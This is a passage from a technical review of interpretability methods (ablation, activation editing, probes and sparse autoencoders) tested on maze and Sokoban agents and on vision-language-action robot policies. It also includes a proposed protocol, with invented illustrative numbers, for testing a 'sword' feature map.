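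Ablation and editing can give opposite answers. Suppose an agent goes for a sword whenever either of two maps, A or B, is active, and both respond to swords. Silencing A changes nothing because B is still active, but activating A in an empty room makes the agent act as if a sword were there. If the agent instead goes for a sword only when both maps are active, silencing A stops it, while activating A alone does nothing. A researcher who ran only the ablation would call A irrelevant in the first agent and essential in the second.

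### What each test leaves open

Changing a scene shows what a map responds to, but not whether the agent uses the map. The change may also alter more than the researcher intended. For example, erasing a sword exposes the floor behind it, and a map that responds to bare floor would react to the floor rather than to the missing sword.

With ablation, the result depends on what "silencing" means. A researcher can set an activation to zero, to its average, or to its value in some other situation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these choices on one scale:

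$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $v$ is the value the researcher writes into the activation. The scale requires two matching situations, such as the same room with and without a sword. $m$ is the midpoint between the activation's values in the two situations, and $\Delta$ is its value in the other situation minus its value in the present one. Setting $\lambda = 1$ leaves the activation unchanged, and setting $\lambda = -1$ replaces it with its value in the other situation.

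Suppose a unit's activation is 0.8 with a sword in view and 0.2 without one, so $m = 0.5$ and $\Delta = -0.6$. Setting the activation to zero gives $\lambda = 2 \times 0.5 / (-0.6) \approx -1.67$. Zero is well below the "no sword" activation of 0.2, and the network may never produce it in play.

Ablation can also make a component seem less important than it is, because other parts of the network may compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the language model GPT-2 small. In a sentence where John gives a drink to someone, three components help the model to name Mary rather than John. The model's preference for the right name has a strength of 2.57, and removing all three components lowers it by only 0.28, because eight others make up for the loss.

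Researchers disagree about how networks compensate for a removed component. Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that become active when the main components fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts are active all along and counteract the main component. Suppose the main component adds 4 to a score and a counterweight always subtracts half of that. Removing the main component also removes the counterweight's −2, so the score falls by only 2. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components in four language models and found that 52 behaved as counterweights. On either account, ablating a component can have a small effect even if the component plays a large role.

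Activation editing has the opposite weakness, since it can produce an effect that the map never has in ordinary use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily edits push activity outside the network's natural range. For example, if the joint activity of two units always stays within a circle of radius 1, combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from the centre. Each value is normal on its own, but the network never produces them together. Grant and colleagues constructed examples in which such unnatural activity produced exactly the behaviour the researcher expected, but for the wrong reason, because it set off a hidden pathway.

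A failed edit isn't conclusive either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose position and goal location could be decoded from its activations. The researchers replaced the activations in one layer with those from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The agent's next action didn't change in any of 456 attempts. Replacing the activations in all layers changed it every time. The information may have been spread over many layers, so that replacing one layer's activations wasn't enough to change the action.

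### Redirecting an agent in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues started from pictures much like the sword overlay and then tested what they saw. Their agent, trained by other researchers, has no hierarchy. It moves through a maze to reach a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes heads for it and sometimes for the corner.

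1. They recorded a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 × 16, which makes 32,768 activations.
2. They moved the cheese around a maze and drew the channels each time. By eye, they picked out 11 channels in which the activity followed the cheese. One of these was channel 55.
3. They replaced the activations of these 11 channels with ones from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes.
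4. They set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, at a position of their choice, and let the network work out its next move from there.

The replacement in step 3 worked fairly well. At the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the agent's preferred move changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

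A control with 11 other randomly chosen channels complicates the interpretation. For this control, Mini and colleagues measured the average change in the agent's move probabilities across all open squares of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position mattered for the cheese channels and not for the random ones, which supports the label. But replacing the cheese channels had 70 per cent as much effect when the cheese hadn't moved, so these channels must carry much other information. Mini and colleagues acknowledge the result is weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely right. They suspect they picked channels with an unusually large influence on the agent's moves.

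The edit in step 4 was more striking. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the place that matched the edited activation. To measure this, the researchers took the direct path to a target square and calculated

$$P = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the agent makes the right move at step $i$ of the $n$ steps. This is a kind of average probability per step, so it allows a fair comparison between near and distant targets.

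They removed the cheese from the mazes and targeted every open square in turn. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, $P$ averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. The difference compounds over a path because it applies at every step. On a ten-step path, an agent with $P = 0.647$ walks straight to the target about 1.3 per cent of the time, and one with $P = 0.695$ about 2.6 per cent. Either agent may still reach the target after correcting a wrong turn.

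An agent that tends to go to the top right will pass many of the target squares even without the edit, so the edit accounts for only part of each figure. Mini and colleagues checked this by comparing an edited agent with the unedited one. The edit raised the probability of reaching a square at any distance from the route to the corner, though distant squares remained hard to target.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. If the network tracked cheese only through the 11 channels, editing them should have worked about as well, so Mini and colleagues concluded that they hadn't found all the ways it tracks cheese. Some of the gap may come from the edit itself, because an isolated value of 5.5, which they chose by trying several on a single maze, doesn't match the network's response to real cheese. In either case, the account of the 11 channels was incomplete,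 which the edits alone would not have shown.

In another experiment, they computed the whole layer's activations with and without the cheese and called the difference a cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and the agent usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the vector had no effect. So even if removing some activity reduces a behaviour, adding it won't necessarily increase that behaviour.

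### Editing plans in Sokoban

A subgoal concerns something that hasn't happened yet, unlike the cheese, which is visible on the screen. Two 2025 studies looked for this kind of plan in agents that play *Sokoban*, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Both studies used the same agent design. The agent has three convolutional layers with memory, each with 32 channels laid out like the board, and it updates them three times before every move. It has no part that sets subgoals and no built-in model of the game.

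Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to look for plans. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. For each square of the board, their probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never.

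The probe for a square received only the 32 activations at that square and had 160 adjustable weights, 32 for each answer. It did far better than a similar probe that received the board, so the network had evidently computed something about its future moves. A probe that also received the neighbouring activations did hardly any better, which means the information about a square is in that square's activations.

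The predictions look like plans when drawn as arrows on the board. Bush and colleagues saw paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets over successive updates until the paths met. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a corridor where it would have cut the agent off from another box, then switched to a longer route. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting.

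These pictures are more informative than an activation overlay because each arrow is a prediction that can be checked against the rest of the game. But a probe can reveal that information is present without showing that the network uses it, as *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) points out. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the plans to test whether the network uses them.

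A probe's 32 weights for an answer such as "left" also serve as a recipe for an edit. If $g_{x,y}$ is the list of activations at a square and $w_k$ is the list of weights for answer $k$, the edit is

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

This raises the probe's score for answer $k$ at that square. If the agent uses the same information as the probe, its behaviour should change accordingly.

They built levels with a short route and a long one, in which the agent normally took the short one. They added "never" to the squares of the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. By rotating and reflecting 25 designs of each kind, they made 200 levels in which the agent itself had two routes and 200 in which a box did. As a control, they made edits of similar size from probes with random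 weights.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probes | Agent's route: random probes | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits used as a control also often put the agent on the long route, presumably because disturbing its preference for the short route can be enough when there is only one alternative. The 56.2 per cent for boxes in layer 1 is therefore only about 25 percentage points better than the control. The results for the agent's own route are much more convincing, though the random probes varied so widely that their averages are rough.

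Bush and colleagues also tried to improve the agent's play. They made 200 levels in which the most appealing first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. Without extra computation time, the agent solved none of them. When they edited its activations to represent a planned step into the corridor, or a planned push that moved the box out of the way, the agent solved levels it had failed, although some edits in some layers worked no better than random ones. The successful edits are strong evidence of what the features mean, because an edit that merely damages the network is unlikely to make it solve a puzzle.

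The strength of the edit also mattered. Multiplying $w_k$ by a small number had little effect, and multiplying it by a large one made the edits fail. Bush and colleagues attribute these failures to activations leaving their normal range. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) later used the probes to compare agents, and showed that a four-layer agent starts with more complete plans than a two-layer agent, but the two-layer agent catches up over the next few moves.

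### Labelling every channel

A probe combines 32 channels, so it doesn't show which of them matter. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 channels of another *Sokoban* agent one at a time and found they could read most of the plan directly from individual channels.

| Group | Where the channels are active | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction | 20 |
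| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Squares on planned paths, with several directions mixed | 29 |
| Next move, local | The agent's own square, for its next move | 4 |
| Next move, everywhere | The whole board, for the agent's next move | 4 |
| Objects | Mainly the targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | No pattern that the researchers could make out | 21 |

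More than a fifth of the channels had no label. Reporting them makes the other labels more credible, because it shows that the researchers didn't find a meaning for every channel.

While labelling the channels, Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the activity in many of them was offset from the board by a square or two, and they had to work out a correction for each channel. Without it, an overlay would have shown a planned push beside the box rather than on it. The white cloud in the sword picture could be displaced for the same reason, in addition to the errors from enlarging the map.

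The researchers then tested the labels by ablation. The first three groups in the table, 59 channels in all, supposedly hold the agent's plan. At every step, the researchers set these channels' stored values to zero and let the network recompute them from the screen, so the channels could carry nothing over from earlier moves. The share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

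Wiping 59 channels might do more damage than wiping 37, whatever the channels contain. To control for this, Taufeeque and colleagues wiped a random 37 of the 59 plan channels, and the share fell by 41.3 per cent. The difference therefore comes partly from the number of channels but mostly from their content.

For the editing test, the researchers took 10,000 moves from ordinary play and tried to make the agent choose a different move each time, comparing edits to labelled channels with edits based on probes.

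| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, everywhere | 99.7% |
| Next move, local | 98.9% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The two next-move groups are among the 37 channels whose wiping did little harm, yet editing them controls the agent almost completely. Both results can hold because the ablation removed only what a channel remembered, and the network can recompute the next move each time. This kind of ablation identifies the channels that store a plan, but it can miss other channels that matter.

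Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a representation that is "predictive, not causal", because probes also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. This seems too sweeping, given that Bush and colleagues used probes to redirect their agent in up to 98.8 per cent of levels. The two tests differed in difficulty, however. Bush and colleagues repeated their edits over a whole episode to tip a choice between two prepared routes, while Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change single moves in ordinary play. A probe may well pick up the right channels along with some irrelevant ones, which would make it useful but imprecise.

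An intervention can correct a description that fits all of an agent's ordinary behaviour. The agent usually pushes boxes by the shortest path, so an observer would say that it prefers short paths. In one of their smaller experiments, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with a path of 13 squares and one of 7, and wrote both into the agent's memory with the last two squares of each missing. The agent completed both plans and chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long path and two from the short one, it chose the short one. The agent apparently chooses the plan that reaches the target first and most strongly. In normal play that is nearly always the shortest path, because the network extends its plans only a few squares at a time.

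Four more agents trained from different random starts had the same kinds of channel, averaging about 26 for box movement and 7 for agent movement. Some behaviour remains unexplained. The agent sometimes alternates between two boxes to save steps, and a small change in the shape of an obstacle can change its plan for no obvious reason.

### A proposal for testing the sword map

Dilokthanakul and colleagues do not report ablating or editing the feature map in their sword pictures, or testing it on a changed scene. A researcher with a trained copy of their agent could do all three. The protocol below is a proposal, and all its numbers are invented for illustration.

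The researcher restarts the game from just before the explorer takes the sword, as in the test of the subgoal signal, and does this in 100 different episodes. This time the signal stays fixed on the sword map (map 17 below), so only the intervention varies.

To test whether the map responds to the sword, the researcher first checks that the sword is still visible in the frame where the map becomes active. If it has already gone, the map can't be responding to the sword itself. If it is still there, the researcher paints the background over it and runs the frame through the network again. A version of the sequence in which the explorer makes the same movements, but the room never contained a sword, would test whether the map responds to his pose or to the place. Suppose the map's mean activation rises by 0.10 in the original sequence and by 0.09 with the sword painted out. Only a tenth of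 the response then depends on the sword. If the response disappears, painting a key in the same spot would test whether the map responds to any small object.

An intervention can change only the score or the inventory. In the frame where the map is active, the researcher restores the old score and, separately, removes the sword from the inventory display. Adding a sword to the inventory display in a frame from another room is just as useful. These edits can affect only activations near the top of the map, because the receptive fields of the others don't reach the display. If the program cuts off the top of the screen before the network receives it, the edits will have no effect, so the researcher should first check the image the network receives.

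To silence map 17, it is better to hold it at the activations it had just before the explorer reached the sword than to set it to zero, which might push it outside its usual range. The other 31 maps are left alone. Suppose the explorer takes the sword in 90 of 100 restarts normally and in 40 with map 17 silenced, while silencing any other map leaves the figure between 85 and 92. This would suggest that the agent relies on map 17 to take the sword. With only 100 restarts, a drop from 90 to 86 could easily be chance.

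If silencing map 17 makes little difference, another map may be compensating. Gong and colleagues' method looks for components whose removal matters more once the main ones are removed. Suppose silencing map 4 alone lowers the count from 90 to 88, but silencing it when map 17 is already silenced lowers the count from 87 to 30. The effect of map 4 has grown from 2 to 57, so it was probably doing the same job as map 17.

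This test concerns map 17 as part of the agent's vision, not as a subgoal. After training, the intrinsic reward for changing the map has no further effect, and the map is only one of 32 inputs to the next layer. To test whether that reward taught the agent to take the sword, the researcher would have to train new controllers with and without the reward, with the trained filters frozen so that map 17 keeps its meaning.

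The researcher can activate the map where there is no sword by copying its activations from a sword frame into the same positions in a frame from an empty room. This keeps each value within its natural range, though the combination with the other maps may still be unusual. The same edit to other maps serves as a control. An agent that treats the activity like cheese in the maze would walk towards it. But if the map is active only when the explorer takes the sword, the agent has never had to walk towards this activity. It would more plausibly behave as if it had just taken the sword, for instance by setting off for the next room.

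| Test | Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sword | The map stays dark | It needs the sword, or something like it, in view |
| | The map still becomes active | It responds to the explorer's pose, the place or the display |
| Change the score or inventory | The map goes dark | It responds to the display |
| | The map stays active | The display is not the cause, provided the network receives it |
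| Silence the map | The explorer takes the sword less often | The agent needs the map's information |
| | No change | The agent doesn't use the map here, or other maps compensate |
| Activate the map | The explorer acts as if he had reached or taken a sword | The activity is enough to cause that behaviour |
| | No change | The activity is not enough on its own |
| | Erratic movement | The edit has probably left the network's natural range |

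Changing the scene and intervening on the map could easily lead to different conclusions. Map 17 might respond only to swords but have no effect on what the explorer does. "Sword detector" would then be right, but these tests would not support "sword subgoal". Or the map might respond to the explorer's jumping pose rather than to swords. Silencing it might still stop him from taking the sword, because the agent uses that pose to time its moves.

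## Can features be matched to milestones systematically?

The claim about the sword map is that a feature is active when the explorer completes a step of the task. To measure this properly, researchers need to list when steps are completed without looking at the activations. They also need to score every feature, including those that match nothing, and test whether the agent uses the features that score well. Several 2026 studies of robots do all three.

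### Policies trained by imitation

The robots in these studies run vision-language-action policies, the same kind of controller as in the earlier tests of swapped instructions. One such policy, OpenVLA, is a language model with seven billion parameters that writes each movement as seven tokens, each with one of 256 possible values. Another, π0.5, has a backbone, the vision-language model PaliGemma, that processes the images and the instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the results to refine random noise into a short sequence of movements over several passes.

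These policies learn mostly by imitating recorded demonstrations. The versions in these studies have no meta-controller, options or intrinsic reward, so no part of them chooses a subgoal. The instruction describes the whole task, such as putting a bowl on a plate. If a feature is active whenever the gripper closes on the bowl, it may help produce the grasp, but training never rewarded the policy for activating it. Matching the feature to the grasp therefore identifies a milestone feature rather than a subgoal.

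Most of the tests use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tabletop tasks each. A rollout is one attempt at a task.

### Sparse autoencoders

A layer of OpenVLA produces 4,096 activations for every token, and nearly all of them are different from zero all the time. A sparse autoencoder rewrites such a list as a few active features drawn from a large set. Each feature has a direction $d_i$, which is a list as long as the original, and the autoencoder approximates the activations $x$ by

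$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of constants. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible while holding most of the $z_i$ at zero, either by penalising their sum or by keeping only the largest few.

Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) can be written as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or as twice the third. The sparse solution uses only the third. If the third direction corresponds to the gripper being above a bowl, researchers can track that over time with a single number, even though the information was spread over both units. Researchers disagree about how often units need to be decomposed this way, as the section on misleading pictures described.

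A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, so someone still has to find out what each feature responds to. If the milestones are already known, researchers could train probes instead. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues take a similar approach in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, where they study whether action-related features are linearly separable. But a sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody thought to look for.

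### Lining up activations with video

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, labelled features by hand. They charted the 50 to 100 most active features of an episode, one per row, lined up with the camera frames, and looked for bursts that coincided with events such as a grasp. For each candidate, they then checked the ten episodes where it was most active. If the bursts lined up with the same kind of event across many episodes, they called the feature general. If it stayed active for long stretches in only one or two scenes, they called it memorised. They left out ambiguous cases.

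Some of the general features follow the task closely. On LIBERO, feature 1129 in the backbone of π0.5 becomes active at each grasp and each placement, so it activates twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. Feature 1902 is active while the robot carries the object. Feature 445, labeled "task completion", is the most similar to the sword map. It becomes active mainly as the gripper approaches the last placement, slightly before the task is complete.

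To sort thousands of features, Swann and colleagues labelled 30 by hand and fitted a formula to them. For LIBERO, the estimated probability that a feature is general is

$$P = \sigma\left(-4.20 + 1.89\,\bar{o} + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,\bar{a} - 0.36\,\bar{\ell}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The four measures are how many times per episode the feature switches on ($\bar{o}$), the share of episodes in which it is active ($c$), its typical peak ($\bar{a}$) and the share of the episode that each burst lasts ($\bar{\ell}$). *Beyond Task Success* (2026) later used these four measures and three others to sort features across several kinds of robot model.

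The formula doesn't include events, and it undervalues milestones that happen once. A hypothetical feature that is active in every episode, with a peak of 1 and bursts lasting 5 per cent of the episode, has a $P$ of 0.87 if it switches on twice per episode but only 0.50 if it switches on once, at the moment of completion. The real values show the same pattern, with 0.91 for feature 1129 and 0.58 for feature 445. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that features active only at the start or end of an episode don't fit their two categories well.

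By this formula, 98.4 per cent of the features in the layer they studied most closely were memorised. The figure was 94.9 per cent for a version of π0.5 trained on DROID, a more varied collection of real-robot recordings. Yet they could interpret 95 of 120 random features from several layers and policies. Most features therefore have a readable pattern that holds only in a few scenes. A feature that is active at the grasp may be specific to one memorised scene, and a single strip of pictures couldn't distinguish it from a general grasp feature.

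They also tested two general features by adding their directions to the policy's activations. With feature 128, which is normally active when the gripper is above an object, the robot hovered over the object without picking it up. With feature 1902, the carrying feature, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one case pushing the basket out of the way. Each feature had its effect in three tasks. But many other features with equally clean activations had little effect or an unpredictable one.

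### Finding the events first

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reversed the order of work by locating the events before looking at any feature. They then scored every active feature against those events.

1. They recorded 50 rollouts of each LIBERO task and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations.
2. They picked out key moments from the path of the gripper alone. A program finds the smallest set of points such that straight lines between them stay within a fixed distance of the real path. If the gripper moves right and then down, the corner becomes a key moment. Most suites had four or five per rollout, and the suite of longer tasks had six or seven.
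3. They grouped the key moments of each task into events, using the camera images, the gripper's position and whether it was open, and how far the rollout had progressed. Position alone would not have been enough, because a grasp and a release can happen in nearly the same place. They kept events that occurred in at least half of the task's rollouts, which left 173 of 230 for OpenVLA.
4. They scored how well each feature's activation around an event matched one of three shapes: a pulse, a step up or a step down.
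5. They silenced the best-scoring features one at a time and measured how often the robot still completed its tasks.

The scoring in step 4 uses a window of five time steps on either side of the key moment. The score for a shape $q$ is

$$s^q = \max\left(0,\ \sum_{\delta=-5}^{5} \tilde{q}(\delta)\, z_{t+\delta}\right)$$

where $z_{t+\delta}$ is the feature's activation $\delta$ steps from the key moment $t$. The template $\tilde{q}$ is the shape after subtracting its mean and scaling it to length 1. Because its entries add up to zero, a feature that stays equally active throughout the window scores nothing.

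A window of only two steps on either side is enough to show how this works.

| Activation around the event | Pulse score | Step-up score | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.2 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.36 | 1.10 | 0.6 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

We would expect the first row from a map that responds to the explorer touching a sword, and the second from a map that responds to the sword in his inventory. A method that picked the most active feature near the event would choose the map in the third row, which is unrelated to the event.

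The overall ranking, however, averages a feature's score over all the events in a suite, so it favours features that respond weakly to every event over those that mark a single milestone. OpenVLA had 37 recurring events in the LIBERO-Goal suite, so a feature that scores 1 at one event and 0 at the rest gets an overall score of 0.03, while a feature that scores 0.2 at every event gets 0.2.

### Silencing the features one at a time

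To silence a feature, Jin and colleagues subtracted its contribution from the policy's activations and left the rest unchanged, including anything the autoencoder had failed to capture. They compared event-aligned features with three other groups: those with high average activation near events, those with high average activation throughout the task, and random features. Each group had five features for OpenVLA and three for each layer of π0.5. The table gives average success rates in per cent, with ranges over four layers for each part of π0.5.

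| Policy | No edit | Event-aligned | Strong near events | Strong throughout | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5, backbone | 96.7–96.8 | 94.2–96.0 | 94.7–96.7 | 94.0–96.7 | 95.8–96.3 |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4 | 0.0–15.2 | 0.0–0.2 | 0.0–0.2 | 73.0–95.7 |

On OpenVLA, silencing an event-aligned feature lowered performance by 19.2 percentage points on average, and the top three features accounted for nearly all of that drop. Silencing a strong feature lowered performance by only about 4 points, and silencing a random one did not lower it. When a feature was active therefore carried information that its strength did not. The two groups of strong features were almost the same, but they shared only 5 per cent of their members with the event-aligned group.

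Silencing any single feature in π0.5's backbone had little effect. The task does depend on the backbone, since silencing 16 random features at once in its first layer cut success on LIBERO-Goal from 97.8 to 8 per cent. Doing the same in layer 16, near the end of the backbone, had essentially no effect. Jin and colleagues point out that the action expert draws on every layer of the backbone, so editing a late layer changes less of its input.

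Silencing nearly any high-scoring feature in the action expert made the robot fail, regardless of how the researchers had chosen it. Features that were simply strong did just as much damage, so this result can't support a claim about events. Jin and colleagues interpret it as broad sensitivity.

### Are the features specific to one milestone?

Jin and colleagues tested whether features were specific to single events. They took the best feature for each of 30 events from the suite of longer tasks and silenced it both in the task with that event and in a different task. If a feature represented one particular step, silencing it should have reduced success less in the other task. On OpenVLA, success fell by nearly the same amount in both, from 55.3 to 37.6 per cent in the task with the event and from 57.6 to 40.2 per cent in the other. A milder edit to the action expert of π0.5 gave the same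 result. Many of these features probably serve general functions such as reaching or grasping, and none has been shown to belong to one subgoal.

The autoencoder also misses some information that OpenVLA uses. When Jin and colleagues replaced the last layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, without silencing anything, success fell from 68.0 to 34.8 per cent, even though the reconstruction accounted for 99.5 per cent of the variance in the activations. In layer 16, it accounted for 99.9 per cent and success fell to zero. OpenVLA chooses one of 256 values for each part of a movement, so a tiny error can change its choice to a neighbouring value, and such errors build up over a rollout. The silencing experiment avoids this damage by keeping the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, but the autoencoder's features are still an incomplete account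 of the policy.

In a comparison using a gentler edit, Jin and colleagues reduced the selected feature by 40 per cent, then made changes of the same size in other directions, including one ordinary unit and a random direction. None of these edits clearly affected OpenVLA, so the evidence for event features in that model comes from silencing them completely. In the last layer of π0.5's action expert, success fell from 99 per cent to 77 per cent for the autoencoder feature, 83 per cent for the ordinary unit and 89 per cent for the random direction. The autoencoder feature was therefore modestly more influential than the ordinary unit.

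Silencing a feature for a whole rollout also reveals little about when the policy needs it. In a further test on the action expert, using rollouts that would otherwise all have succeeded, silencing the selected feature throughout reduced the success rate to 16.7 per cent. Silencing it only during the last 30 steps before completion reduced the rate to 71.1 per cent, and silencing it during an earlier 30 steps, when it was most active, reduced it to 58.3 per cent. A claim that a feature matters at a particular milestone requires evidence from time-limited edits like these.

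Amplifying features had a smaller and less predictable effect. Amplifying one feature by 50% made the robot lift a bowl about 6 centimetres higher without dropping it, but that feature came from the random group. Another, which the ranking had selected, added 7 centimetres in a different task. When Jin and colleagues gave the robot an unrelated instruction, amplifying a lifting feature did not produce the lift. The unedited robot still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 attempts despite the unrelated instruction.

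### Is it a step of the task or a place on the table?

In LIBERO's demonstrations, a given object is nearly always in about the same place. A feature that is active when the robot grasps the bowl might therefore represent the bowl, or only the place where the bowl usually stands. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) distinguished between these possibilities in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then copied all the activations from two late action-expert layers, rather than a single feature, into the policy when it was given a different scene and instruction.

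With those activations, the robot repeated the recorded movement in 99.6 per cent of cases and completed the task in front of it in only 2.6 per cent. If the activations had meant "pick up the bowl", the robot could have looked for a bowl in the new scene. Random changes of the same size made the movement resemble the recorded one no more often than chance. On a real robot arm, the researchers also moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position and closed on empty air or picked up whatever was there.

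Grant and colleagues conclude that the action expert stores movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that the vision-language part mainly determines the task. They acknowledge that the coordinates might be relative to the scene, since they never shifted a whole scene. The effect was also much weaker in two other policies, at 52 and 57 per cent.

Video can therefore mislead anyone labelling features, even when thousands of frames fit the label. "Grasping the bowl" and "closing the gripper at this spot" describe the same frames until someone moves the bowl. Jin and colleagues' key moments have the same weakness, because they come from the gripper's path. They also miss any event that leaves the path unchanged, such as an object slipping out of the gripper.

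Grant and colleagues' results with autoencoders support some of the other cautions. Silencing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the policy. They also found that averaging the activations of all tokens before training the autoencoder, as Swann and colleagues did, can discard information π0.5 needs. Its success rate was 81 per cent when each token was reconstructed separately, but 3 per cent when the reconstruction came from an autoencoder trained on averaged activations. This doesn't undermine Swann and colleagues' steering results, because they added a direction to the original activations.

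### Features that signal failure

A milestone that the robot fails to reach can be as informative as one it reaches. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ran OpenVLA 500 times on the suite of longer tasks, and it succeeded 51.6 per cent of the time. For each feature, they took the 30 rollouts in which its activation, averaged over 40 steps, peaked highest, and counted the successes. OpenVLA succeeded in 28 of the 30 rollouts for feature 1578 and in only one of the 30 for feature 480.

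They then found the moment at which each feature rose most sharply and had a vision-language model describe the video. In one task, feature 480 rose when the robot reached a moka pot and stayed there without lifting it. In another, it rose when the robot held a mug near an open microwave, so its meaning depended on the task. To check the descriptions, they had another model use them to predict which new clips would activate the feature. Given one clip with high activation and one with low, the model picked the high-activation clip about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent when given a different feature's description.

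Some of the failure features may reflect the difficulty of a task. For three of them, all 30 rollouts came from the task of putting two moka pots on a stove, which OpenVLA completed in only 6 of 50 attempts. If a feature unrelated to the outcome were strongest in 30 random rollouts of that task, those rollouts would include at most one success about 3 per cent of the time. Among 2,048 features, a few could easily show this pattern by luck. Feature 480 is harder to dismiss because its rollouts came from four tasks. Rogers and colleagues describe all these features as markers of success or failure rather than causes.

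To test whether the warning comes early enough to be useful, they also restored saved moments from failed rollouts and let the policy continue four times from each. They set the "point of no return" at the moment after which none of the continuations succeeded. A strict alarm based on the features caught 33 per cent of failures before this point and went off falsely in 14 per cent of successful rollouts. A more sensitive alarm caught 88 per cent, but its false-alarm rate was 64 per cent.

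The most demanding rule for naming features comes from Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", and labelled every simulated frame automatically. A feature gets a concept's name only if the concept is true in at least 90 per cent of the cases in which the feature is active, a share called precision. The name must then pass the same test on new episodes. The hypothetical sword map from the section on misleading pictures would fail because its precision is 8 per cent.

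The required recall, the share of the concept's occurrences in which the feature is active, is only 5 per cent. A feature named "bowl grasped" may therefore be inactive during most grasps, so although its activity is good evidence of a grasp, its inactivity is not evidence that none occurred.

On OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to ordinary units, random directions and an untrained copy of the model, and it produced no names for any of them. On π0.5, the autoencoder's features covered 42 to 53 concepts in each of four tasks, compared with 13 to 16 for ordinary units. Ahmed and colleagues argue that Swann and colleagues found so few general features because they averaged over tokens and relied on names untested on new episodes.

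Forcing named features to stay active moved OpenVLA's arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. On π0.5, it moved the arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Keeping the feature for one direction active reduced the share of movements in that direction from 36 to 6 per cent. The name correctly described when the feature was active, but the feature's effect was the opposite of what the name implied.

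Ahmed and colleagues' alarm based on named features detected failures about as well as one based on all the activations. Explaining the failures was harder. A language model given the record of named features correctly identified the type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases on OpenVLA. The researchers attribute this to a list of concepts that covered too few stages of the tasks.

### Applying this to the sword agent

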